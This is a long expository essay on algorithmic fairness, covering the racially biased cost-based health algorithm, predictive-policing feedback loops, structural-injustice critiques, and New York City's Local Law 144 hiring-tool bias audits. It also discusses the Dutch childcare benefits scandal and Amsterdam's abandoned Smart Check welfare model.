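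The sample consisted of insured primary care patients, 6,079 Black and 43,539 white, whom a large academic hospital treated between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

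The score was roughly calibrated as a prediction of cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But the score was a poor measure of health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Both results hold because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, with a gap of $1,801 per year among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

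Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lower spending on Black patients. Poor patients find it harder to travel to appointments or take time off work, even with insurance, and Black patients are more likely to be poor. Race could also affect spending directly, for example through discrimination by doctors or distrust of them. One trial randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors, and those with Black doctors took up more preventive care. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one might expect if they received care later.

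To estimate the effect on the program, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation sorted patients by illnesses the researchers already knew about, while a working algorithm has to predict them, so the second figure is not an estimate of what a better algorithm would achieve.

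A second experiment is probably a better guide. The researchers trained three models in the same way on the same data, changing only the outcome variable. The Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs (from emergencies and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The chronic-condition model was somewhat worse at predicting spending. Its highest-risk patients accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% under the total-cost model.

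Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random within each band of scores. After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Using an outcome variable that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

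The study shows how useful the statistical reading can be. Its main test is a calibration test, and the algorithm could be repaired without changing how hospitals treat anyone. But the algorithm had passed the same test when the outcome was cost. To know that they should also check calibration against illness, the researchers had to suspect that the relationship between spending and need differs by race. That suspicion came from decades of research on unequal access to care.

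In *Assessing risk, automating racism*, a comment in the same issue of *Science*, Ruha Benjamin welcomed the study but objected to some of its language. She wrote that Black patients do not "cost less" so much as "they are valued less". She also rejected the idea that Black patients' lack of trust is the problem, arguing that the medical profession had earned their distrust. She imagined a cost-based tool assessing Henrietta Lacks, an African American woman who went to Johns Hopkins Hospital with cancer in 1951. In this scenario, the tool underestimates her needs and the hospital sends her home, where the cancer advances. In reality, the hospital admitted Lacks to a segregated ward, and she died. Benjamin argues that a tool with no column for race can reproduce the effects of openly racist rules, because those rules shaped the spending it learns from.

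The study's data cannot show how much of the $1,801 is due to Black patients being valued less and how much to other causes, such as poor transport. Benjamin has better support for her warning that focusing on the algorithm's bias could distract from the conditions behind it. Using a new outcome variable does not change the gap in spending or in health. The Black patients in the sample had an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses, and the white patients had 1.2.

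A model trained on illness would accurately reproduce this second inequality, much as the lender's model reproduces the inequality in incomes. That accuracy would help the worse-off group, because the hospital gives more care to people with high illness scores, whereas the lender refuses loans to people with a high risk of default.

### Decisions that change later data

Police learn of some crimes from residents and discover others on patrol. Officers can only discover crimes in the neighbourhoods they patrol, so patrol decisions affect which crimes enter the data. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined how this could affect PredPol, a program that forecasts crime from the type, place and time of past crimes. To estimate drug offences without relying on police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population of Oakland, California.

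By this estimate, the rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but the police data showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as in places outside them. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police data for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. They then ran a simulation that assumed officers would observe 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to the data for later days. The forecasts for targeted places increasingly exceeded those for the rest of the city.

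*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn of coloured balls to show why this happens. One officer patrols two neighbourhoods, one red and one black. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the neighbourhood of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The balls represent crime records, which determine where the officer goes next.

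If the neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the urn settles on a random mix of colours whose odds depend only on the starting balls, so the officer never learns that the rates are equal. If the rates are 10% in the red neighbourhood and 11% in the black one, the black neighbourhood should get about 52% of the patrols. Suppose the urn happens to hold 20 red balls and 80 black ones. The chance that the next added ball is black is

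(80 × 0.11) / (80 × 0.11 + 20 × 0.10) = 8.8/10.8 ≈ 81%.

This is higher than the 80% already in the urn, so the black share tends to grow. The same happens at every other mix, and in the long run all the patrols go to the black neighbourhood.

Ensign and colleagues also found a correction. If police spend 90% of their time in one neighbourhood and 10% in the other, the department discards 90% of the crimes that officers discover in the first and 10% of those in the second. If the crime rates are equal, the two neighbourhoods then contribute equally to the data. In simulations with the Oakland data, the corrected forecasts moved towards the true crime rates. The correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, so it might not work if they search some people more readily than others.

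The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much of the data comes from patrols. Of the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents, the busier one should have received 56.7% of patrols. The urn model sends it 100% if only officers' discoveries count. If residents' reports count as much as officers' discoveries and reflect the true crime rates, the paper's formula gives about 60%, which is still too high, but only slightly.

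Defending PredPol, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler similarly note in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that most such programs forecast crimes like burglary, which victims report. They analysed a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Every day, officers received a map of 20 small areas to patrol, drawn up by either PredPol's algorithm or a police analyst. The map was chosen at random, and officers were not told its source. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the mapped areas roughly doubled on algorithm days, but so did crime there, and the number of arrests per crime was similar or lower.

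Two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol, though the random assignment makes the result harder to dismiss. A more important limit is that the algorithm was compared with analysts' maps. If those maps were already biased, an equally biased algorithm would pass, and Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the arrests were biased overall. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) also compares PredPol with an older method, hot-spot mapping, using data from Baltimore. Both produced feedback loops and racial bias over 300 simulated days. PredPol amplified the bias faster but was fairer and more accurate on average.

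The Markup (2021) points out that the Oakland study did not use predictions that PredPol had made for any police force. Other critics said that PredPol does not forecast drug crime and uses crime reports instead of arrests. Lum, who worked at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data also included reports that led to no arrest, and that residents' willingness to report crime varies between neighbourhoods too. This seems right, but differences in reporting would only put a bias into the data. For the bias to grow, patrols must also affect what enters the data, as they probably do most for drug offences. The two sides are closer here than they look, since Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a program forecasts discretionary crimes or arrests.

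The same kind of loop can occur in lending, because a lender never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid.

### Structural injustice as the diagnosis

Nobody in the lending example has made a technical mistake, but on one version of its history the result still seems unjust. Some philosophers explain what is wrong in such cases using Young's idea of structural injustice, in which many ordinary actions together deprive some groups of opportunities.

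Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, adapts Young's story of Sandy, who loses her home and cannot afford another. In Kasirzadeh's version, the same happens to Mandy, in a city where a large technology company has driven up the price of housing. Under public pressure, the company offers low-interest loans through an algorithm that satisfies a fairness measure. Mandy gets the maximum amount, and the company boasts that it has put social justice into practice. But rents are as high as before, and Mandy will probably end up with a large debt.

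Kasirzadeh argues that most fairness measures come from theories of distributive justice, which ask how to divide goods such as loans or accurate predictions. But some injustices lie in the processes that leave people needing those goods, and redistributing the goods may not change those processes. The fairness of Mandy's loan is therefore "largely beside the point". As a remedy, Kasirzadeh proposes Young's account of responsibility, in which everyone who takes part in an unjust process shares a duty to help change it, whether or not they are to blame. The duty varies with a person's power, privilege, interest in change and ability to organise with others, so the company has a greater duty than one of its programmers.

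The example supports a weaker conclusion than "beside the point", because it is set up so that the loan does Mandy little good. If the loan had been enough for a deposit on a flat, a biased algorithm that refused it would have seriously wronged her, whatever the company was doing to rents. Kasirzadeh allows for this elsewhere in the paper, describing distributive and structural justice as complementary rather than competing. That position is more defensible, and it still implies that a company cannot meet its responsibility for high rents by passing a fairness test on its loans.

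Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, redefine AI bias as occurring when an AI system interacts with other social factors to exacerbate existing inequalities, so that some groups carry undeserved burdens while others receive unearned benefits. They trace this bias through the development of medical AI, starting with the choice of which problems to work on. Cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people in the United States, receives 3.4 times as much research funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which mostly affects Black people and is about as severe. The data is another source of bias, since most of the medical data used to train algorithms comes from three states. Bias can also arise when hospitals use the finished algorithm, because wealthy hospitals can use it to assist their doctors, while poorer ones may have to rely on it in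 place of doctors.

Lin and Chen therefore hold that a model that performs equally well for every group can still help to reproduce an unjust structure. Their account explains how the health algorithm could be biased even though its manufacturer predicted cost correctly and left out race. It is less clear about the lender. Suppose the lender's model makes the gap between the groups no wider than it would have been under the loan officers it replaced. It is hard to say whether the model "exacerbates" an inequality without first specifying the alternative. The same question came up when researchers compared PredPol with police analysts.

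Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, partly avoid this difficulty. They propose judging the use of an algorithm by whether it perpetuates or mitigates racial stratification, so a system that keeps a racial gap in place can count against its users. But institutions would have to do more to meet this broader test, since even a lender that changed nothing would be open to criticism.

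### Compounding injustice

According to the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, a single institution compounds an injustice when it takes the effects of an earlier wrong as its reason for treating the victim worse, and so carries the harm further. Hellman argues that this counts against the decision even if the institution had no part in the earlier wrong and its information is accurate, though other considerations can outweigh it.

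Kassam and Marino describe, for example, the insurance industry's norm of actuarial fairness, under which premiums should match each customer's expected losses, whatever causes those losses. If racism has given Black people worse health and they need more expensive treatment, the norm would in principle require insurers to charge them more, even though the insurers did not cause their worse health.

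Hellman's idea of compounding injustice can distinguish the two histories that the parity measures could not. A lender that refuses members of group B because employers have kept them out of permanent jobs compounds the employers' injustice, whereas a refusal compounds no injustice if the group consists of young people starting their careers. The health algorithm also compounded injustice, because it assigned Black patients less care based on low past spending, some of which probably resulted from earlier neglect.

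The idea is harder to apply to individuals. Suppose that without the employers' discrimination, 80% of group B would have had secure incomes, as in group A. Then discrimination caused the insecure incomes of 400 of the 600 people in group B who have them, and the other 200 would have had insecure incomes anyway. The lender cannot tell which are which. If it relaxes its rule for all 600, it helps 200 people whom the employers did not wrong in this way, while 200 people in group A with the same incomes get nothing. It could relax the rule for everyone with an insecure income, but that would cost more. Hellman's principle gives the lender a reason to bear some cost but does not determine how much.

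### Algorithm, institution or background

One way to find the source of an unfair result is to change one factor at a time and see whether the unfairness goes away. For the health algorithm, changing the outcome variable removed 84% of the measured bias while the rest of the health system stayed the same, so the design had a fault that the manufacturer could fix. But Benjamin points out that the original tool might have worked similarly for everyone if institutions had valued Black patients more. Both claims can be true, because the bias arose from the combination of unequal spending and the decision to predict spending, and changing either would have reduced it.

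The predictions in the lending example are already exact, so they need no repair. A change in background conditions would be enough to remove the disparity between the groups. If 80% of group B had secure incomes, the same model with the same cut-off would approve 80% of both groups and refuse 14% of the would-be repayers in each. The lender could also change its own practice. If it let borrowers pay less in months when they earned less, and this raised repayment among people with insecure incomes from 60% to 76%, everyone would pass the 75% cut-off, although incomes would be as unequal as before.

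Correcting crime data for where police patrol can, at least in simulations, stop the feedback loop in which forecasts keep sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods. But it doesn't change which offences police pursue or how officers treat the people they meet. A department could adopt the correction and still send officers to look for drugs only in poor neighbourhoods.

Lin and Chen find support in Hedden, who accepts that the unfairness may lie in society's background conditions instead of the algorithm. This seems right in the lending example, where it would be odd to call the model unfair for correctly predicting that people with insecure jobs miss more payments. If the employers discriminated, they wronged group B. The lender may do a further wrong if it could offer workable terms and does not. Whether that is wrong depends on what the terms would cost and how much a lender owes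 to people whom others have wronged, and changing the model would settle neither question.

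## How the statistical reading narrows the questions asked

A lender cannot use a fairness measure to work out what it owes to people whom employers have wronged. Some critics go further and argue that these measures lead people to stop asking such questions. These critics often accept the numbers but object to what they measure. Philosophers of explanation have a way to make this objection precise.

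### Explaining the only A in the class

Haslanger's *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (2015) borrows an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance that a class of 50 will receive one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful final exam and gets the A. She gets it because her exam is the best in the class. Its originality and thoughtfulness are not enough to explain the grade, because if ten students had written exams like that, nine of them would still have missed the A.

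Garfinkel treats an explanation as an answer to a question, and a question as a contrast between what happened and what might have happened instead. In a class where the teacher's curve allows only one A, someone might ask why a particular student got it. This question takes the curve as given and contrasts the result with another student getting the A, so comparing the exams answers it. If someone asks instead why there is only one A, the contrast is with a class that has several. The exams are irrelevant to that question, because every student could have written a better one without adding an A. The answer has to come from the teacher's reasons for grading on a curve.

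Haslanger applies the idea to a couple, Lisa and Larry, who are equally talented, educated and experienced and have no prejudices about gender roles. They have a baby and cannot afford decent childcare. Women in their community earn on average 75% of what men earn, so it makes sense for Lisa to give up her job. Employers come to expect women to leave. They become reluctant to hire women for demanding posts, and they pay less for the jobs that women mostly do, so the next couple faces the same choice.

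Lisa's wish to do what was best for her family explains why she quit, but it doesn't explain why quitting was her best option, or why women with quite different personalities and histories make the same choice. Haslanger thinks that if we explain the pattern only by women's preferences, it will look like something to respect, and we will miss the injustice. If Lisa later applies to the engineering firm, its program will treat her years at home as an input, and it may predict her rating correctly without anyone having asked why she spent those years at home.

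As with Young's story of Sandy, a structural explanation does not by itself establish an injustice. A grading curve that allows only one A, for example, might be a fair way to award a single scholarship.

The same contrast applies to Broward County's use of COMPAS.

| Subject | Question on the statistical reading | Question on the structural reading |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Do Black and white defendants with the same score have new arrests equally often? | Why do Black defendants in this county have more new arrests? |
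| Outcome variable | How well do arrests measure offending? | Why do police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others? |
| Detention | Among people who would have no new arrest, does the county detain Black and white defendants equally often? | Why does the county detain people for what they might do? |
| Remedy | Which cut-off would reduce the gap in errors? | What would help more defendants to avoid a new arrest? |

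The questions in the middle column mostly assume that the county detains people according to predicted risk, and they compare defendants under that policy. The questions in the right column treat the policy or its background as something that could be different. Data could help answer both kinds of question. A researcher who wanted to know why Black defendants have more new arrests would need a good deal of data, but the COMPAS file would contain little of it.

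### The framing trap

Computer scientists learn early to treat a component as a black box, describing only its inputs and outputs so that they can reuse it elsewhere. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that this habit causes trouble when the aim is fairness. They describe five resulting mistakes. One, the framing trap, is modeling only part of a system when the goal is to enforce a social criterion such as fairness over the whole.

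Selbst and colleagues distinguish three ways of drawing the boundary. In the algorithmic frame, developers ask only how well a model predicts recorded outcomes from its inputs, and fairness cannot be defined. In the data frame, developers also examine the inputs, the outcomes, and people's group membership, so they can measure disparities and try to correct them. Most fairness research uses this frame. The sociotechnical frame also includes the people and institutions that use the predictions.

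The main example is a pretrial risk score. The score estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime, but the outcome that matters to the defendant is the judge's choice of release, bail or jail. A vendor might guarantee that its tool, used with certain cut-offs, will keep the racial disparity below some percentage. Suppose the tool flags 30 of every 100 Black defendants and 30 of every 100 white defendants. If judges jail 24 of the flagged Black defendants, 15 of the flagged white defendants and no one else, the detention rates are 24% and 15%. The court's decisions then violate demographic parity even though the tool's recommendations satisfy it exactly.

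*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan 2025) cites Megan Stevenson's study of Kentucky's risk assessments. Introducing them benefited white defendants more than Black defendants, though the scores were no more racially biased than the judges' own discretion. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. Within any one county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release. An auditor who looked only at the scores, or only at releases in a single county, would have missed the statewide gap.

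Stevenson found the gap by measuring release decisions across a larger system, so the framing trap is not an argument against measurement. Selbst and colleagues accept that avoiding the trap means giving up the reusable component that made abstraction attractive to developers, because a tool designed around the habits of one county's judges may not work in the next.

Selbst and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that it is a category error to call a technology fair or unfair apart from its social context. The health algorithm that predicted cost challenges this claim. Its manufacturer removed 84% of the measured bias by changing the outcome variable, and it seems reasonable to say that the tool became fairer. They could answer that nobody would have known to change the variable without knowing how hospitals spend money on different patients. That is right, but it only shows that judging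 the tool requires context, not that the tool cannot be judged.

### If COMPAS had no racial gap

Narayanan co-wrote a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning, and he describes the five years it took as an exercise in disillusionment. In his essay, he asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in it.

Several objections would remain. Detaining people because of predicted risk means jailing them for crimes they have not committed, which is hard to reconcile with treating them as responsible for their own choices. Defendants may be unable to understand or challenge a score. Where many people are jailed, the harm extends beyond those detained. Narayanan asks readers only to see that these objections are separate from the racial gap, not to accept them. For example, a county that jailed every defendant before trial would satisfy demographic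 parity and error-rate parity, because every group would have a detention rate and a false positive rate of 100% and a false negative rate of zero.

A complaint about COMPAS could concern how defendants fare compared with each other, what the state owes to any defendant, or what the system does to everyone else. Narayanan thinks the first kind of complaint has come to dominate. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022), a survey of 58 critiques published between 2015 and 2021, reports a similar argument from Ben Green and Lily Hu that treating parity as fairness sidesteps whether a tool's purpose is just. Green adds that a tool's purpose can go unexamined because researchers have rigorously measured how jail prevents reoffending, at least while people are inside, but have not measured many of the alternatives to punishment in a form that suits machine learning. A county that builds on the available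 data will therefore tend to get a tool for deciding whom to lock up.

A fairness researcher could reply that equal error rates were always meant to be one requirement among several, and that others can work on the ethics of pretrial detention. Narayanan accepts that many people do. His complaint is about where attention and effort have gone, and it depends on what has happened when institutions adopted the measures.

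### Hiring tools that pass a bias audit

Hiring is Narayanan's main example. Vendors sell software that scores applicants on recorded video interviews, or on games such as one that tests how long a person waits before popping a virtual balloon. Bias audits have become standard in this industry, and vendors advertise the results. But Narayanan knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent audit of validity, meaning whether the scores predict job performance. When journalists tested a video tool called Retorio, it gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses.

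A worthless tool can easily pass a bias audit. If the engineering firm's program gave every applicant a random score, men and women would clear the cut-off about equally often, and the ratio of their selection rates would be close to 1. Narayanan has called some of these products "elaborate random number generators".

Narayanan thinks such a hiring tool does harm even without a disparity by race or sex, because it is demeaning to have one's chances depend on performing for a machine. Employers mostly use these tools for jobs in places like shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the psychologists and software engineers who build them, so the burden falls on people with lower incomes. An audit that compares applicants for the same job cannot detect this, because they all face the same tool. Narayanan accepts that ordinary interviews also predict performance poorly, and suspects that this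 is why employers don't much mind whether the software works. It saves them money and spares them from admitting that they don't know how to choose people. He calls the fairness audit "a bandage for a bandage" because it patches software that itself only covers up this problem.

New York City requires such audits by law. Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, forbids employers to use an automated employment decision tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023, according to the *AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

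Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, explain what the auditors have to compute. For a tool that selects people, they report the share of each group that the tool moves forward. For a tool that gives scores, they report the share of each group that scores above the median. They then calculate

impact ratio = a group's rate / the rate of the group with the highest rate

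for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. For the engineering firm's program, the women's impact ratio is 0.6. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and go on using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

Selbst and colleagues describe the federal four-fifths guideline, which uses this ratio, as the first step in a longer inquiry. After a plaintiff shows a disparity, the employer has to show that the test is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can then argue that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminates less. New York's audit requirement includes only the first step. But even under federal law, an employer has to show that a test is valid only after someone has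 shown a disparity, so an employer whose tool rejects people at random might never have to do so.

### How New York's audits worked in practice

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They asked 155 students to act as job seekers and search the employers' websites. The search turned up audit reports from 18 employers, or 5%, and notices to candidates from 13, or 3%.

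The 95% of employers with missing audits may not all have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, and two firms with identical software can reach different answers. A missing audit might therefore mean that a firm has no such tool, thinks its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell which it is. They also point out that employers have a reason to stay silent, since publishing a bad ratio could invite a discrimination case that costs far more than the fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

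Gerchick and colleagues spent over a year looking for published audits and found 116, in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study's finding that 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8, because those ratios came from only 13 reports, and a 4% share of low ratios is slightly more than one per report on average. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

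The true ratios could be better or worse than those reported, because 83% of the audits lacked race or sex information for some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.9, and the sex of another 25 applicants is unknown. If all 25 were women the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45/125, or 36%, and the ratio would be 0.72. If all 25 were women it selected, the ratio would be 1.12. With this kind of calculation, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. They recognise that the applicants with missing information are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same demographic make-up as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

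Some audits had little connection with real hiring. The law allows "test data" where employers have too few records, and some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so those audits provided no information about how real applicants were scored.

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, found that the city rarely caught violations. It covered DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which itself conducts bias audits under the law. The state auditors found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, whereas DCWP had found one, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports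 that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how DCWP handled complaints. A summary on the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) adds that DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI, which is when applicants most need a regulator. The city has promised improvements. In April 2026 the law was still in force, and RiskTemplate expected the Comptroller's 13 recommendations to push DCWP towards looking for violations itself.

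Much of this failure came from letting employers decide whether the law applied to them and from weak enforcement, with the regulator finding one violation in 32 companies. A law that required validity studies would also have failed under those conditions. The choice of a statistical measure caused a separate problem that would remain even with perfect enforcement, because applicants could look up the impact ratios but could not find out whether the tool assessed anything relevant to the job.

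There is also some evidence that people think the audits cover more than they do. When the law took effect, some news outlets said it required companies to prove that their software was free of racial and gender bias. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that announced whether tools had "passed", including tools for which most applicants' demographic data were missing. They could not find a published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

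### Amazon's delivery areas and three causes of lasting harm

In 2016 Amazon used a data-driven system to choose the neighbourhoods where it would offer free same-day delivery. The company said it had considered efficiency and cost. According to Narayanan's summary of an investigation by Bloomberg reporters, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a qualifying neighbourhood. He suspects the system picked up the effects of segregated housing, unequal incomes and different shopping patterns, though he acknowledges that the full details are not public.

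This disparity is fairly easy to measure, but measuring it doesn't establish how much smaller it should be, or how much money Amazon should lose to reduce it. Narayanan points out that someone could write a fairness definition to justify almost any answer. He thinks the public should argue about such matters through democratic politics, and that even a philosophically brilliant definition will meet fierce resistance if most people find its consequences unacceptable. He also calls Amazon's cost-cutting approach unjust before any such argument has taken place, which is in some tension with this position. But he could hold that opinion of Amazon as one citizen among many and still deny that experts should settle the matter by choosing a formula.

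Narayanan gives three reasons why algorithms still cause harm after a decade of fairness research. In some cases, a disparity is a symptom of a broken institution, such as a hiring process that would work badly with or without software. In other cases, people have no effective way to get an explanation of a decision or appeal it. In still others, like Amazon's, the disagreement is political and research cannot resolve it. He thinks companies and governments have generally been willing to fix a problem when it was only a discriminatory algorithm. His examples include changes to Facebook's advertising system and to a risk tool used by British police, as well as Amazon's decision to drop its résumé screener.

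Narayanan's classification is useful, but it rests on well-known cases. He did not sample harmful systems and count how many were repaired with the help of a fairness measure. Journalists are more likely to write about a scandal than about a bank that fixed its model after an internal audit, so the measures may have done more good than his list suggests.

### Welfare fraud in the Netherlands

Narayanan's example of a missing appeal is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. During the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many of them to pay back everything they had received, sometimes because of a small mistake on a form. Many families fell deeply into debt. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the prime minister and his cabinet resigned the following month.

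The authority had used a risk model to select applications for closer inspection, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection regulator ruled that this was discriminatory. It was a serious wrong in itself, and an auditor with access to the model could have found it quickly. But if the authority had removed nationality and made the model's false positive rates equal, parents would still have had to repay everything for a minor error and would still have had great difficulty getting anyone to listen, so the same number of families might have been ruined, with a different mix of nationalities.

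Amsterdam later tried to avoid such problems with a welfare model called Smart Check, which was meant to identify which applications to investigate. Reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* described the attempt in 2025. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a type of model that people could inspect. In tests on past cases, it still wrongly flagged people of non-Dutch nationality or non-Western background more often than others. The developers reweighted the training records to reduce this bias, and in 2023 the city tried the model on new applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned it.

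The pilot is good evidence that measurement is useful. The developers had taken every reasonable precaution, and the city might have kept the model if it had not checked the results on real applicants. But a council representing welfare recipients had objected to the city using an algorithm to look for suspects among people asking for help, and better error rates could not have answered that objection.

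### Three versions of the complaint

Critics who say that measurement narrows the questions asked could mean that it logically rules out other questions, that it displaces them in practice, or that it prevents reform. Each claim needs different evidence, and writers who criticise fairness measures often switch between them.

The statistical reading does not logically require researchers to ask narrower questions. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a comparison of software engineering with the human sciences, warns that reducing fairness to the distribution of results hides the material conditions behind them. The warning is reasonable, but researchers can measure a distribution without reducing fairness to it, and they also use numbers to study the conditions themselves. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending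 various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is so bad that detention is justified only for people who pose an extremely high risk of serious crime, and that no existing risk tool can identify such people. Hypothetical choices are imperfect evidence, and other methods might give a different result, but Stevenson and Mayson used measurement to examine whether a county should detain people for predicted risk, without comparing groups.

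Most work on allocating benefits takes the budget for benefits as fixed and tries to choose the recipients better, but researchers can also calculate whether it would be better to provide more benefits. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, it is better to help more people and choose them less precisely. Say a city has €1 million for grants of €1,000. If it spends €200,000 on a model that picks someone in need 70% of the time, it can make 800 grants, and 560 will reach people in need. If it instead uses a simple rule that is right 60% of the time and costs nothing, it can make 1,000 grants, and 600 will reach people in need.

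The claim about practice has better support. New York's law made employers publish selection rates but nothing about validity, and vendors advertised the results. In Europe, *Beyond Debiasing*, a report by Balayn and Gürses for the campaign group EDRi, examined policy documents from before the EU's AI Act and found that they favoured "debiasing" datasets as the way to deal with discrimination. This approach lets technology companies decide what counts as discrimination and when they have done enough about it. In the foreword, Sarah Chander of EDRi writes that the whole policy conversation centred on technical debiasing "to the general exclusion of other governance solutions". Lau (2025), in *Rewriting the Narrative of AI Bias*, similarly argues that the finished Act's risk categories, data checks and transparency rules treat bias in medical AI as a defect to correct, when much of it comes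 from decades of research that took white men as the norm.

The European evidence is weaker than these critics suggest. The AI Act also prohibits some uses of AI, including predictions, based solely on profiling, that a person will commit a crime. So the discussion of debiasing did not prevent legislators from considering whether some systems should exist. In New York, it is far from clear that the city would have required validity studies if it had not required bias audits, and it might have required nothing. To show that one question displaced another, a critic needs some reason to think that people would otherwise have asked the displaced question.

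Defenders of the measures reply that such measures often draw public attention to neglected questions. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), by Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, describes computing as a diagnostic, which can measure a social problem precisely even where it cannot solve it. The paper adds, in a passage Narayanan quotes, that computing "can foreground long-standing social problems in a new way". Narayanan thinks this works partly because bias is easier to quantify in one central system than across thousands of separate decisions by judges or managers. Racial disparities in American courts were already known in 2016, but ProPublica's figures led people who had never thought about pretrial detention to argue about it. Narayanan and his textbook co-authors hold that every fairness measure is at best a diagnostic, which may reveal that a whole decision-making system is discriminatory,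 and that nobody should treat one as a constraint to satisfy.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants to stop measuring, but a weaker defence of current practice, because a diagnostic only helps if someone follows it up. Local Law 144 does not require a New York employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.6 to find out why it is so low. The diagnostic also has to test for the right problem. For example, a hiring tool that scores people at random shows no disparity to investigate.

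The claim that fairness measures forestall reform is the most serious of the three and has the least evidence. The best historical case in Weinberg's survey comes from Rodrigo Ochigame. When American civil rights and feminist activists objected to the way insurers sorted customers by risk, the industry promoted "actuarial fairness" as technical and apolitical. The argument shifted from whether insurers should sort people this way to whether their predictions were accurate. In the 1970s, credit-scoring companies likewise appealed to statistical objectivity to stop legislation that would have banned their scores. These cases suggest that companies can use a fairness standard to resist regulation, but they don't show that the reforms would have succeeded otherwise. Actuarial fairness also happens to suit insurers, whereas demographic parity would often forbid the result they want.

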